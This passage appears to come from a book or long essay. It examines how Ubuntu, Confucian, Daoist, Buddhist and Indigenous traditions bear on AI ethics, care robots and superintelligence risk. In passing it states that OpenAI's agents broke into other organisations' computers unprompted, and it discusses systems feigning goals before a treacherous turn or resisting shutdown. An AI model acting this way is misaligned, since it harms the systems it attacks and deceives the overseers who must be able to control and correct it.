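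Some differences between countries come from material conditions rather than values, though. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a doctor in California who asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs made a Mexican immigrant keep missing his HIV-positive son's appointments. The father drove a bus for low pay and couldn't afford to miss work. A committee that responds to every gap in AI ethics by adding another ethical tradition could make the same mistake, since a family without electricity or a doctor may not object to Western ideas of fairness.

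### When narrowness is unjust

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that the narrowness of AI governance does more harm than leaving a good idea out of a guideline, which the next edition could fix. Their reason is that the countries and companies that ignore other people's ideas also have power over those people. They use three concepts to describe the resulting wrongs.

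Cultural imposition means forcing one society's values, customs or rules on another, as colonial governments did. Gwagwa and Mollema quote African scholars who fear that chatbots with a gendered personality could bring new expectations about how women should behave, much as colonial rule eroded indigenous women's rights. Laws can have a similar effect. A company in Ghana that wants European customers has to follow European AI rules, which Ghanaians had no part in making. Gwagwa and Mollema object to the way Western values are imposed, not to the values themselves.

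The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where a group has had too little part in shaping shared understanding, so its members can't make sense of an important experience or can't make others understand it. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for instance, women struggled to explain what their employers were doing to them. Gwagwa and Mollema's examples include an AI system that doesn't recognise an indigenous people's concepts for their local environment. The people understand each other, but someone who uses such a concept to report a danger to the river may get an answer about something else. Gwagwa and Mollema also apply the term to users who distrust their own knowledge because a chatbot sounds authoritative. That is closer to what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads people to believe a speaker less than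 they should.

Philip Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere in other people's choices without having to answer to them. Someone can dominate others without ever using that power, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Suppose a health ministry runs its rural clinics on a foreign company's model. The company can raise the price, withdraw the model or change what it will discuss with patients. The patients can't vote out the company's directors, and the ministry can't afford to train its own model. On Pettit's view, the company dominates the patients even if it treats them well and they never think about it.

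Domination is the most serious of the three charges because it doesn't depend on any difference in culture. The patients would be just as powerless even if they agreed with the company's engineers about everything, and a company that trained its model on Buddhist ethics could dominate them too. The dominant power needn't be Western. Gwagwa and Mollema describe a market in which the United States leads in platforms and software, China in infrastructure and Europe in legislation. Representing more values in the guidelines would do little to reduce domination, while competing suppliers, a right of appeal or a model that the ministry could run itself would do more.

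Protecting local values can also mean protecting local rulers. Hagerty and Rubinov discuss a Saudi government app that sent men text messages about the movements of their female relatives. The app supported a rule that women needed a male guardian's consent to travel abroad. It fit the Saudi state's values, but some women rejected those values and protested on Twitter, an American platform.

Gwagwa and Mollema want governments to recognise cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice as significant global risks, alongside the existential risk from superintelligence. They add that which outcome people consider worst depends partly on their culture's idea of intelligence. That may be true of a future in which everyone has a digital companion, which some would welcome and others dread, but it is much less plausible for human extinction.

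### Attempts to broaden the debate

In 2019 IEEE, an international association of electrical and electronics engineers, made one of the earliest attempts to broaden AI ethics beyond Western traditions in its handbook *Ethically Aligned Design*. The chapter "Classical Ethics in A/IS" (autonomous and intelligent systems) criticizes a Western "monopoly" on ethics, but also warns against dismissing all Western influence as colonial. It has sections on Buddhism, on the sub-Saharan tradition of Ubuntu, which holds that people become persons through other people, and on Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion.

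The chapter is narrower than it looks. The committee lists Confucianism among its subjects but gives it no section, and it admits that hardly anyone had studied AI in the light of Ubuntu. It also contrasts "scientifically led" ethics with Buddhism, which it calls a worldview because, it claims, Buddhists simply assume that liberation from suffering is good. Buddhist philosophers have argued with one another for some two thousand years, so the committee is ranking Buddhism by a Western standard and misapplying it. For programming moral rules into machines, the committee recommends Western theories based on duties and consequences.

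The section on Shinto repeats a popular idea that the religion makes Japanese people unusually comfortable with robots. But Hagerty and Rubinov report that most Japanese families are unwilling to let robots care for elderly relatives.

The committee says little about machines taking over. In its discussion of Western ethics, it says that the fear of becoming spectators or slaves, "whether realistic or not", depends partly on how people talk about machines. Later it warns against "dystopian assumptions" and claims that the behaviour of algorithms depends solely on their design. It doesn't argue that a takeover is impossible, and it doesn't base these remarks on Buddhism, Ubuntu or Shinto. Later events have also weakened the claim about design, since OpenAI's agents have attacked targets nobody told them to attack.

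Jared Bielby, who chaired the committee, told The World (2018) that it wasn't offering "black-and-white answers". The handbook's first two versions inspired a series of technical standards, according to IEEE's own summary, and one of these sets out how engineers should deal with ethical concerns while designing a system. But the handbook as a whole inspired those standards, and its sections on non-Western traditions mostly recommend further study and dialogue.

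In 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. This gave governments with no guideline in Jobin and colleagues' list a formal say in a common text. *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* notes that the Recommendation has ten principles, among them proportionality, fairness, safety and doing no harm. These principles would be familiar in London or Washington, even though a much wider group of governments agreed on them. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, but UNESCO has since offered countries a way to assess how ready they are to apply it.

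Gwagwa and Mollema hoped that another UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact, then still under negotiation, would rest on two kinds of consensus. Governments would agree on which benefits and harms matter most, without letting a single tradition decide, and then on an inclusive procedure for coordinating rules and setting standards. Gwagwa and Mollema doubted that the compact could achieve this, because it came out of an unjust world order. They also pointed out that powerful states can agree at other people's expense, as European governments did when they divided up Africa at the Berlin Conference of 1884.

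UN members adopted the compact in September 2024. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. These give poorer countries a regular place in the discussion, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can make a company change a model. The UN also represents governments, which don't always speak for the people they govern. For example, a Saudi delegate would be unlikely to object to the travel app.

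### Shared words

If guidelines everywhere contain the same principles, it may not matter much who wrote them. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of the 84 documents they reviewed, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. In the foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020*, Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, called the more than 180 sets of principles then available "largely repetitive". She saw a clear consensus on some principles, but criticised most AI ethics initiatives for focusing on the West.

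The repetition is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. Most of the documents come from the West, so much of this consensus is among Western writers. Writers elsewhere may also borrow the wording of well-known guidelines, as the citations in Chinese papers suggest, and agreement that comes from copying doesn't make a view more likely to be right.

Documents that use the same words can also differ in substance. Corrêa and colleagues describe how two governments' documents treat privacy. The Chinese white paper of 2018 accepts that AI can gather information about people beyond what they have consented to. An Indian discussion paper on national strategy calls for a mass effort to make people aware of how others use their data, so that their consent is meaningful. Both documents support privacy, but the Chinese one would give an official much more room to search phone records without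 anyone's permission.

Views on AI ethics differ between types of organisation as well as between West and non-West, and a trade unionist in Berlin may have more in common with one in Nairobi than with a local software company. Jobin and colleagues found that companies tended to promise benefits for their customers, while other organisations wanted AI to benefit society, humanity or "all sentient creatures". Some writers understood justice as unbiased data, others as a right to appeal against a decision or a fair share of the profits. They also disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

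Only six of the 84 documents mention solidarity, mostly in connection with job losses, although the IEEE committee identifies relationships between people as central to both Buddhist and Ubuntu ethics. A rule that protects each person's data separately may not prevent harm to a whole village, for example if an insurer uses a few residents' records to raise everyone's premiums. Even if all the villagers controlled their own records, they would have no say in what their neighbours' records revealed about them.

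## What non-Western traditions say about AI and superintelligence

The villagers could protect themselves only by deciding together what an insurer may do with their records. Several non-Western traditions start from relationships like the ones between these villagers, and applying them all to one case is the easiest way to see what each adds.

The ethicists Heather Draper and Tom Sorell put this case to focus groups of older people and carers. Nina is 70 and lives at home with a care robot. A stroke left one side of her face drooping slightly, but she has recovered the use of her arm. She is polite to her friends but shouts at her daughter, who now dreads visiting, and two cleaners have refused to work for her. The robot won't help until she says please. Nina is furious and wants it reprogrammed.

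In *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots*, Elder reports that many participants, especially older ones, thought a mere robot should not control Nina. They said she couldn't help being rude and that correcting her would violate her autonomy. These reasons conflict, because behaviour she can't control isn't an exercise of autonomy. Draper and Sorell concluded that the robot may insist on manners if this helps Nina return to ordinary social life. They based this on her long-term interests and her agreement to rehabilitation, which are typical grounds in Western medical ethics.

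### Ubuntu

Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, distinguishes two versions of Ubuntu, whose best-known saying is that a person is a person through other persons. In the first, people should seek community because that is how they become fully human. In the second, which the philosopher Thaddeus Metz developed and Segun prefers, good relationships matter in themselves, and an action is right if it honours people's capacity to live in harmony with others. Living in harmony involves identifying with others, by thinking of oneself and them as "we", and showing solidarity, by helping them and sharing their joys and griefs.

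On either version of Ubuntu, Nina's wellbeing includes her relationship with her daughter. If the robot cooks and cleans so well that the daughter stops coming, Nina may be safer and better fed but worse off. A Western doctor would also worry about loneliness, but mainly as something Nina feels. On the second version, Nina and her daughter have both lost something even if Nina is content.

Ubuntu also changes who must consent to the robot's recordings, since its cameras film Nina, her daughter and any cleaners. University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a relational idea of privacy, in which people share responsibility for data and oversee its use together instead of giving permission one by one. On this view, Nina's family and carers would jointly decide what the robot may keep. They would still need a way to settle disputes, because Nina might want to delete a recording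 that her daughter wants to keep as proof of abuse.

Other people affected by the robot live further away. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu*, point out that computer chips depend on Congolese cobalt, while Africans have little say in how AI develops. *Beyond a buzzword* cites work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe on African women harmed or displaced by mines and electronic waste sites. Many of them farm and care for relatives, so Nina's robot might relieve one daughter while making it harder for these women to look after their own families. Exploitation is wrong under most moral theories, but a designer who judges a product by the relationships it creates is less likely to forget these women.

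Segun thinks people could include the robot itself in their moral community. In Metz's theory, someone can belong to a relationship by receiving solidarity as well as by giving it. People could therefore include animals, trees or care robots without first finding out whether they are conscious. Autonomous weapons would probably not qualify, because people are unlikely to feel solidarity with them. This standard gives manufacturers an incentive to make robots appealing, since large eyes and a gentle voice could earn a robot moral standing that a more useful but uglier machine lacked.

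Ubuntu bears on superintelligence mainly through its idea of a person. The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi argued in 2020 that Ubuntu defines personhood by relationships, where Western thought had used rationality. On that definition, surpassing everyone at every intellectual task would not make a machine a superior kind of person.

Ubuntu also makes a benevolent remaking of the world less attractive. If machines met every need, people would have fewer occasions to depend on and help one another and so, in the first version of Ubuntu, fewer chances to become fully human. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people who are no longer needed will lose power. Ubuntu implies that they would also lose some of this mutual dependence, even if they stayed rich and kept the vote. Gwagwa and colleagues are more concerned with a nearer danger, that Africa will again supply the resources for an industrial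 revolution and miss most of its benefits.

### Whether Ubuntu can represent Africa

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that Ubuntu is clear enough to guide engineers or common enough to count as the ethics of a continent. Developers can't work out what to build from the saying that a person is a person through other persons, which became the popular definition of Ubuntu only in the early 1990s. Writers have since described Ubuntu as an ideology, a doctrine and a philosophy, and have applied it to business as well as justice. It appeared in South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 but not in the present one. Metz's own definition of African ethics leaves out the Arab north.

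Yilma also found no mention of Ubuntu in the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's comes close, with a list of concepts that includes people, peace and solidarity. Egypt's charter on responsible AI describes Egypt as the first Arab or African country to adhere to the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

These findings are good evidence that African governments don't base their AI policies on Ubuntu. They are weaker evidence about Ubuntu's merits, just as the absence of Kant's ethics from the German government's AI strategy would be weak evidence against his ethics. The complaint that Ubuntu is vague is more serious. The conclusions about Nina depend on particular versions of Ubuntu and on facts about her family and the robot's supply chain, so someone who knew only the slogan couldn't have reached them.

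Ubuntu's supporters have made similar complaints. Nyamnjoh, in *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, warns that debates often reduce Africa's contribution to Ubuntu alone, and that using it uncritically risks tokenism. According to the University of Cape Town, a typical article lists the problems of AI, presents Ubuntu as a remedy for individualism, praises care and harmony, and stops there. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) also finds most discussions of Ubuntu and trust in AI somewhat superficial. A fair test is whether deleting the word "Ubuntu" would change the conclusion. It would change the proposal for joint decisions about Nina's recordings, but not a general call for caring AI.

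Mensah and van Wynsberghe do better because they criticise Ubuntu as well as use it. They argue that patriarchal versions of it can keep women subordinate. In Nina's case, an appeal to family harmony could easily become a demand that her daughter do unpaid work and put up with abuse, which nobody would ask of a son.

### Confucian ethics

In Confucian ethics, people have duties that come with their roles as parent, child, ruler, minister or friend. Filial piety, the duty of children to care for and respect their parents, is central. Elder shows that important Confucian texts reject the common view that filial piety means obedience. The philosopher Xunzi said a child should disobey when obedience would endanger the parents, disgrace them, or lead to uncivilised behaviour. The legendary king Shun married without asking his cruel parents because they would have refused, and the refusal would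 have made him bitter towards people he had a duty to love.

Children also have a duty to remonstrate, or to object respectfully when their parents do wrong. Elder suggests that a robot could help by responding only to polite requests, or by saying "that's not nice" when Nina insults someone. Draper and Sorell's justification would weaken if Nina were dying, because she would have little social life to return to. Elder's justification would still hold, because Nina's rudeness would damage her relationship with her daughter, and being a good parent is part of living well.

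Confucian writers have also discussed who should object, and in what tone. In some families, a gentle word from the daughter will work better than a rebuke from a machine. In others, the robot can give the daughter enough rest and distance to return without resentment. Elder is wary of robots that adapt to their owners, because one that learned from Nina might copy her abuse.

Not all Confucians welcome these robots. Sun and Li (2025), in *The Realization and Limitations of “Filial Piety Ethics” in Robotic Caregiving*, match three levels of robotic care to the traditional duties of supporting, pleasing and respecting parents. But *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?* argues that machines lack real emotions and virtue, and that relying on them may weaken a family's sense of responsibility. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, discusses Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not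 a vessel, meaning a tool with a fixed use. Many scholars conclude from this remark that a virtuous machine is a contradiction in terms. Seok thinks designers could still give a system a definite role, such as adviser or companion, and train it in that role's duties. Nina's robot doesn't need to be virtuous to fetch her medicine, so the sceptics' objection matters most if her daughter uses the robot to replace visits.

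Some non-Confucian families also object to robot carers, and Chinese families differ among themselves. Participants in *The role of cultural values and norms* said that people in some regions, such as Chaoshan in southern China, find it unacceptable to leave a parent's care to outsiders. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, moral obligation was also the main reason for refusing a robot, and one participant said that people who use robots want to "throw their parents away". Islam also teaches a duty to parents, and in the Qur'an God tells believers not to speak even a word of annoyance to them as they age. *Filial piety and older adult caregiving among Chinese and Chinese-American families* cites similar ideas in African, Native American and European cultures. Confucian writers, however, worked out in unusual detail how to care for a parent who behaves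 badly.

People also have a duty to remonstrate with their rulers. In one story that Elder quotes, Confucius says that a good king of a large state makes no mistakes if seven of his ministers dare to object. By that standard, a superintelligence that governed well but ignored all criticism would be a bad ruler, and so would a world government that had locked in its founders' values. But criticism works only if the ruler listens. The philosopher Mencius went further and defended the killing of a tyrant, but people couldn't overthrow a superintelligence that controlled the army.

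The emphasis on roles has a similar limit. Seok cites an argument by Kim and Strudler that people should give robots role obligations instead of rights, because rights set people and machines against each other and roles encourage teamwork. That may be good advice for Nina's household, but people working with a far more powerful machine would want some protection against it, including rights of their own that it couldn't override.

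### Daoism

D'Ambrosio (2025), in *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, acknowledges that the two main Daoist classics, the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*, contain nothing about AI, but he uses them to question how people think about it. According to the second chapter of the *Daodejing*, once everyone knows the good as good, there is already something that is not good. A sage therefore responds to circumstances rather than fixing on an ideal and imposing it on the world. Daoists think that the world has patterns which people can follow but never fully know or control.

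AI developers usually look for patterns to predict and control. D'Ambrosio points out that such predictions can be self-fulfilling. If a program sends police to a district, they find crime there, and the arrests become further evidence that the district is dangerous. Nina's robot could make the same mistake. If its maker sets it the goal of keeping her blood pressure low, it might learn that her pressure rises when her daughter visits and recommend shorter visits. Mother and daughter would then have less practice at getting on, the next visit would go worse, and the data would seem to prove the robot right. A more accurate prediction wouldn't help, because the mistake is to treat calm as the only good, and sometimes the robot should leave the two of them to argue.

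This restraint suits relationships better than emergencies. If Nina has fallen and broken her hip, a robot should help her without hesitating over whether her safety is really good.

D'Ambrosio doubts that people could build a superintelligence and align it with human values, since they can't easily know those values or put them into code. Many people who fear an AI takeover also worry about badly specified goals, but they usually respond by looking for better goals or safer ways to learn them. Someone with D'Ambrosio's outlook might doubt that any fixed set of goals is safe to combine with so much power. He believes that more humility in how people think about, use and develop AI would ease many of its problems. But a company that slowed down out of humility could still fall behind one that didn't.

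In a famous story from the *Zhuangzi*, an old man is watering his garden with a jar that he fills at a well. A traveller recommends a well-sweep, a pole on a pivot that would water far more ground with much less effort. The gardener replies that he knows about the device but would be ashamed to use it, because people who rely on machines develop machine-like hearts. A critic of care robots could quote this story, and a supporter could quote the same book's advice to adapt to changing times, so the book is a poor guide to what people in China think about AI now.

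### Buddhism

The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom bases Buddhist AI ethics on interdependence and non-self, the doctrine that nobody has a fixed and separate self. In The Good Robot's *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (2022), he says that people become more compassionate when they see that everything is connected. He uses "machine enlightenment" as a metaphor for perfectly good technology, an ideal that guides development even if nobody ever reaches it.

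Hongladarom (2024), in *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, proposes the relief of suffering as an ethical basis on which all cultures could agree. He argues that everyone wants to be happy and avoid suffering, so nobody would have to become a Buddhist to accept it. The proposal is easy to accept partly because it leaves out the most distinctive Buddhist claim, that only an understanding of emptiness (the idea that things have no inherent nature) can end suffering permanently. Utilitarians also want less suffering, but many people would reject that claim. Hongladarom says an AI code based on Buddhist ethics would look much like a European one, though he expects it to pay more attention to inequality.

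Buddhism gives more distinctive advice in Nina's case. Miao (2026), in *The anthropomorphization of AI and the concept of Buddhist compassion*, bases a design for care robots on four attitudes: goodwill towards everyone, compassion for suffering, joy in other people's happiness, and calm. Miao writes that a robot's goodwill should not depend on the user's mood or identity. A robot that withholds help until Nina says please would seem to break that rule. Compassion for the daughter means the robot shouldn't encourage the shouting either, but it would answer calmly and keep helping. Elder's Confucian robot, by contrast, could refuse to help for the sake of the relationship, so an engineer who asked for "Eastern values" would get two conflicting specifications.

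Miao also proposes a component that looks for signs of distress and changes the robot's plans to relieve it. This requires the robot to monitor Nina constantly, and software that reads emotions from faces could mistake the effects of her stroke for sadness.

Buddhists disagree about what kind of thing a robot is. Interest in robot monks has grown, and South Korea reportedly ordained its first, Gabi. In NUS's *Why Robot Monks Cannot Replace Human Faith* (2026), the scholar Chia argues that AI can't replace religion, partly because robots are not sentient beings. The Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori, whom Georgetown's Berkley Center cites, maintains that everything, including AI, has Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. Nina's insults hurt only people if Chia is right, but on Mori's view the robot may deserve respect too.

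The most ambitious Buddhist proposal, *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), addresses superintelligence itself and recommends building four qualities into advanced systems. Mindfulness would help a system notice and correct its errors, and emptiness would keep it from pursuing any single goal too rigidly. Non-duality, the absence of a sharp line between self and others, would give it less reason to treat people as opponents. Boundless care would lead it to try to help all beings.

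A system that held its goals loosely would have weaker reasons to gather resources or resist being switched off, which addresses the relevant step in Bostrom's argument. But it might also hold the goal of not harming people loosely. It would also be hard to test whether a system held its goals this way, because a language model can discuss emptiness fluently after training on texts about it, and a system preparing a treacherous turn would have strong reason to do so.

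Even if the training worked, the result might surprise its designers. People kill tens of billions of farm animals each year, so a superintelligence that cared equally for all sentient beings might put strict limits on humans for the animals' sake. Some Buddhists would welcome that, but it would still remake the world in a way most people hadn't chosen.

### Indigenous thought

In the essay *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite ask whether AI could be among the beings to which people have obligations. They draw separately on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, in which animals, places or stones can be relatives, and they don't claim to represent all Indigenous peoples. They want people to treat AI with respect, not as a mere tool or a slave. Part of that respect is considering where the machine comes from, since its metals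 were once part of somebody's land.

Western University's *Inclusive, non‑Western Ethical Frameworks for GenAI in Higher Education* reports that Indigenous scholars emphasise respect, reciprocity and accountability to the community. A major concern is that AI systems will misrepresent Indigenous knowledge or take it without permission.

If Nina were a Hawaiian or Lakota elder, she might tell the robot about songs, medicines and family history. Some of this knowledge might belong to her family or community, with rules about who may pass it on and when. In that case, her consent alone wouldn't entitle the company to train a model on the recordings. Ubuntu also supports joint decisions about data, but here a particular people already has the authority to decide, and the company can ask them. Reciprocity would also create obligations towards the robot, such as repairing it and disposing of its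 materials responsibly. The manufacturer would have obligations to families who had come to depend on its robots, and would fail them by switching off robots that stopped making money.

Writers on superintelligence often ask how people can control it. *Making Kin with the Machines* starts from what people and machines might owe each other. That is a good corrective if machines can suffer, because controlling them completely could then amount to slavery. It offers less protection against a takeover, since a superintelligence that didn't need people might not return their respect. Many Indigenous peoples have already seen newcomers with more powerful technology remake their world and call it progress. That history is a reason to be cautious even about a singularity scenario that its supporters describe as benevolent.

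### Alarm and calm in China

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre, draws on tradition to give three reasons why there has been less panic about existential risk in China than in the West. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't place humans above everything else, so a more capable being is less of a shock. The *I Ching*, an ancient classic, presents constant change as normal. All three traditions also emphasise self-improvement, so their followers look first to human conduct for the source of danger.

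None of these reasons makes extinction easier to accept. People who believe in powerful immortals would still have reason to fear one that threatened to take their land, and Buddhists who believe that everything passes still seek medical care. Song also mentions that many Chinese philosophers don't expect machines to surpass human intelligence. That forecast alone could explain their calm, and it is little guide to how they would react if they changed their minds.

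Song's article contains other evidence against a simple contrast. According to Song, the belief that humans stand above nature is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, so its absence from the classics doesn't explain modern attitudes well. Song also reports that many Chinese philosophers worry about human autonomy and want respect for nature to guide, and sometimes suppress, AI. Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, especially about robots caring for elderly parents, so Nina's robot may trouble them more than a superintelligence would.

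Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* explains that the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, disagrees with the calmer philosophers and treats superintelligence as an existential risk. Zhao sets out conditions for surviving it. People would need almost unlimited energy so that they didn't have to compete with machines for it. Engineers would have to build in a device that destroys any system that tries to change its own programming. The world would also need a new political order based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia* ("all under heaven").

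Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao* reviews the book in which Zhao developed these ideas in 2022. For Zhao, the danger begins when a machine becomes self-aware and can rewrite its own rules. He thinks only a *tianxia* system, a world order that excludes nobody and serves shared interests, could control such risks.

Zhao may have set the threshold too high, because OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers although no one had shown that they were self-conscious. His safeguards are also weaker than they sound. A machine clever enough to rewrite itself might disable the device first, and plentiful energy wouldn't prevent competition for land or minerals. A world authority could stop a reckless laboratory, but it could also lock in its own values, which is Hanson's objection to the long reflection. Zhao bases his response to an existential risk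 on a classical Chinese idea, while Song finds reasons for calm in the same heritage, so the heritage alone can't explain either attitude.

Some leading Chinese scientists share Zhao's concern. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of three. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 that machines could match or surpass the human brain, and that it was still unclear whether people would meet "angels or devils". He helped write a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence and signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. But he hopes that AI will help people overcome their physical limits, and has since said that the right response to a sharp spear is a stronger shield.

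Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, which he calls the "45° law" after the line they would make on a graph. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines became as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He thinks intelligence requires some freedom from control. His most immediate worries have included ordinary ones, such as biased algorithms and fraud with fabricated images. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

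Chinese experts usually avoid contradicting the Communist Party in public, so we can infer little from their silence on a subject, but more from their warnings. Logogram found most of these warnings in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, so they probably weren't meant mainly to impress foreigners. Much of what these scientists propose also resembles the work of Western researchers.

### What surveys can and can't explain

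Public attitudes do differ greatly between countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey of 25 countries, not including China. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. In an earlier survey, reported in Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index*, the polling company Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

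| Country | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|
| China | 83% |
| Indonesia | 80% |
| Thailand | 77% |
| Canada | 40% |
| United States | 39% |
| Netherlands | 36% |

China, Thailand and South Korea fit Song's explanation. But Indonesians, most of whom are Muslim, were slightly more positive than people in mostly Buddhist Thailand. An explanation based on the three Chinese traditions would not account for Indonesia, or for why Greeks and Brazilians are so much more worried than people in many other countries without a Confucian or Buddhist past.

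Trust in government may explain part of the difference. In Pew's survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but only 22 per cent of Greeks did. People whose incomes rose as new technology arrived may also expect more from further inventions than people whose wages stagnated. Some of the gap may come from the polling method. Ipsos interviews people online, and in countries such as China and Indonesia its respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population.

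The questions also concern daily life and consumer products, not extinction. Someone can like a translation app and still fear superintelligence, as many employees of AI companies do. Researchers could test whether tradition affects that fear by asking people in the same country about existential risk and comparing those who hold traditional beliefs with others of similar age, income and trust in government. Song's explanation would have real support if Chinese Buddhists were less worried than similar Chinese people with no religion.

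Even a widely shared tradition may have little influence on government policy. Hongladarom says that 95 per cent of Thais are Buddhists, yet the first principle in the Thai government's guideline on AI ethics is that AI should make the country more competitive. He attributes this to the bureaucracy's decades-long emphasis on economic development, and wonders how competitiveness could count as an ethical principle.

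## Should a culturally broader debate come first?

The Thai case suggests that a tradition needs more than followers to influence how a country uses AI. Its scholars also need money, time and the attention of the people who write the rules. Someone who thinks singularity scenarios already get too much of all three might want AI ethicists to bring in neglected traditions before doing anything else.

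### The priority argument

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attention, money and law-making time for the ethics of AI are scarce.
2. Singularity scenarios take more of them than they should.
3. A debate that drew on more of the world's moral traditions would do more good with them.
4. So such a debate should come first.

Resources are scarce when someone divides a fixed total, such as the sessions at a summit or a foundation's yearly budget. Scarcity is less clear for the world as a whole, since foundations promised more money for work on present harms after the 2023 warnings about extinction. Broadening the debate also uses partly different resources, because a translator of Swahili legal texts and a specialist in the inner workings of language models rarely apply for the same grant.

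The claim that singularity scenarios get too much attention has less support. Existential risk gets only a small share of the news coverage of AI's harms, and hardly any ethical guidelines focus on it, so removing superintelligence from the guidelines would leave them about as narrow as before. Catastrophe does dominate the leading companies' rules for stopping a release, but whether that is too much depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would matter, which nobody can determine by counting documents.

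The benefits of a broader debate are also hard to predict, because a debate helps only if people act on it. It can expose mistakes that a narrower group would miss, such as training data that contain no Mozambicans. But a conference on Ubuntu would not by itself make a health ministry less dependent on the foreign company whose model its clinics use.

Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would also require that any attention singularity scenarios lose goes to neglected traditions. But after the Bletchley summit, catastrophic risk lost its place at the top of the agenda mostly to economic opportunity.

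The argument also compares two different kinds of thing, because superintelligence is a subject, while breadth depends on who discusses a subject and with which ideas. When Zhao Tingyang uses the idea of *tianxia* to work out how humanity could survive superintelligence, he both broadens the debate and contributes to discussion of the singularity. A panel of six American law professors on biased hiring doesn't discuss the singularity, but it doesn't broaden the debate either.

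### Money, timing and authority

"Coming first" can also mean several things. Suppose a group of governments sets up a $100 million fund for AI ethics. The governments could give the largest share to broadening the debate, pay for consultations in every region before paying for anything else, or let a culturally broad group decide what the money is for.

The case for giving a culturally broader debate the largest share of funding is weak. Interpreters, visas and travel grants cost much less than experiments on the most capable models, so the debate could be very important without needing most of the money.

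A better argument for consulting people early is that they can change little about a system once engineers have built it. But if the fund consulted for two years before repairing the faulty benefits system, another 200 people would wrongly lose their payments. The repair does not need a worldwide consultation, because it is already clear that a benefits office should pay people what it owes them.

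The case for sharing authority is the strongest, because it needn't take much money from other work and experts can't settle the questions involved by themselves. An engineer may be able to estimate how likely a model is to escape control, but has no special knowledge of how much surveillance people should accept to prevent it. The people who would live under that surveillance have at least as good a claim to decide.

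### Who decides which risks count

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, apply this reasoning to the whole study of existential risk. Both were working in the field at the time, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" combining transhumanism, utilitarianism and strong longtermism has dominated the field.

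These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity, which he describes as roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A nuclear war that killed everybody would qualify, but so would a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, even though many people would be delighted with that future.

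Cremer and Kemp think few people share the beliefs behind the definition. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association's members, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular belief can be true, but they object to letting a small group with unusual values decide which risks everyone else should run.

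They also object to the philosopher Toby Ord's version of the long reflection, which would likewise begin only once humanity was safe. Ord defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, and nobody can identify such threats without some idea of what that potential is. So at least part of the debate about values has to come early.

Extinction is an exception, because Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding it. A broad debate needn't discuss whether it would be bad if AI killed everyone, but it would have plenty to discuss about the remedies, including whether slower technological progress would be a sacrifice or a relief.

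Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for making these choices democratically. The future of the species is a communal project, so anyone who excludes some people's views needs a compelling argument. A varied group is also more likely to find the right answer. Finally, voters can block extreme measures, such as the "freedom tags" that Bostrom once described, whose cameras and microphones would let the state monitor everybody.

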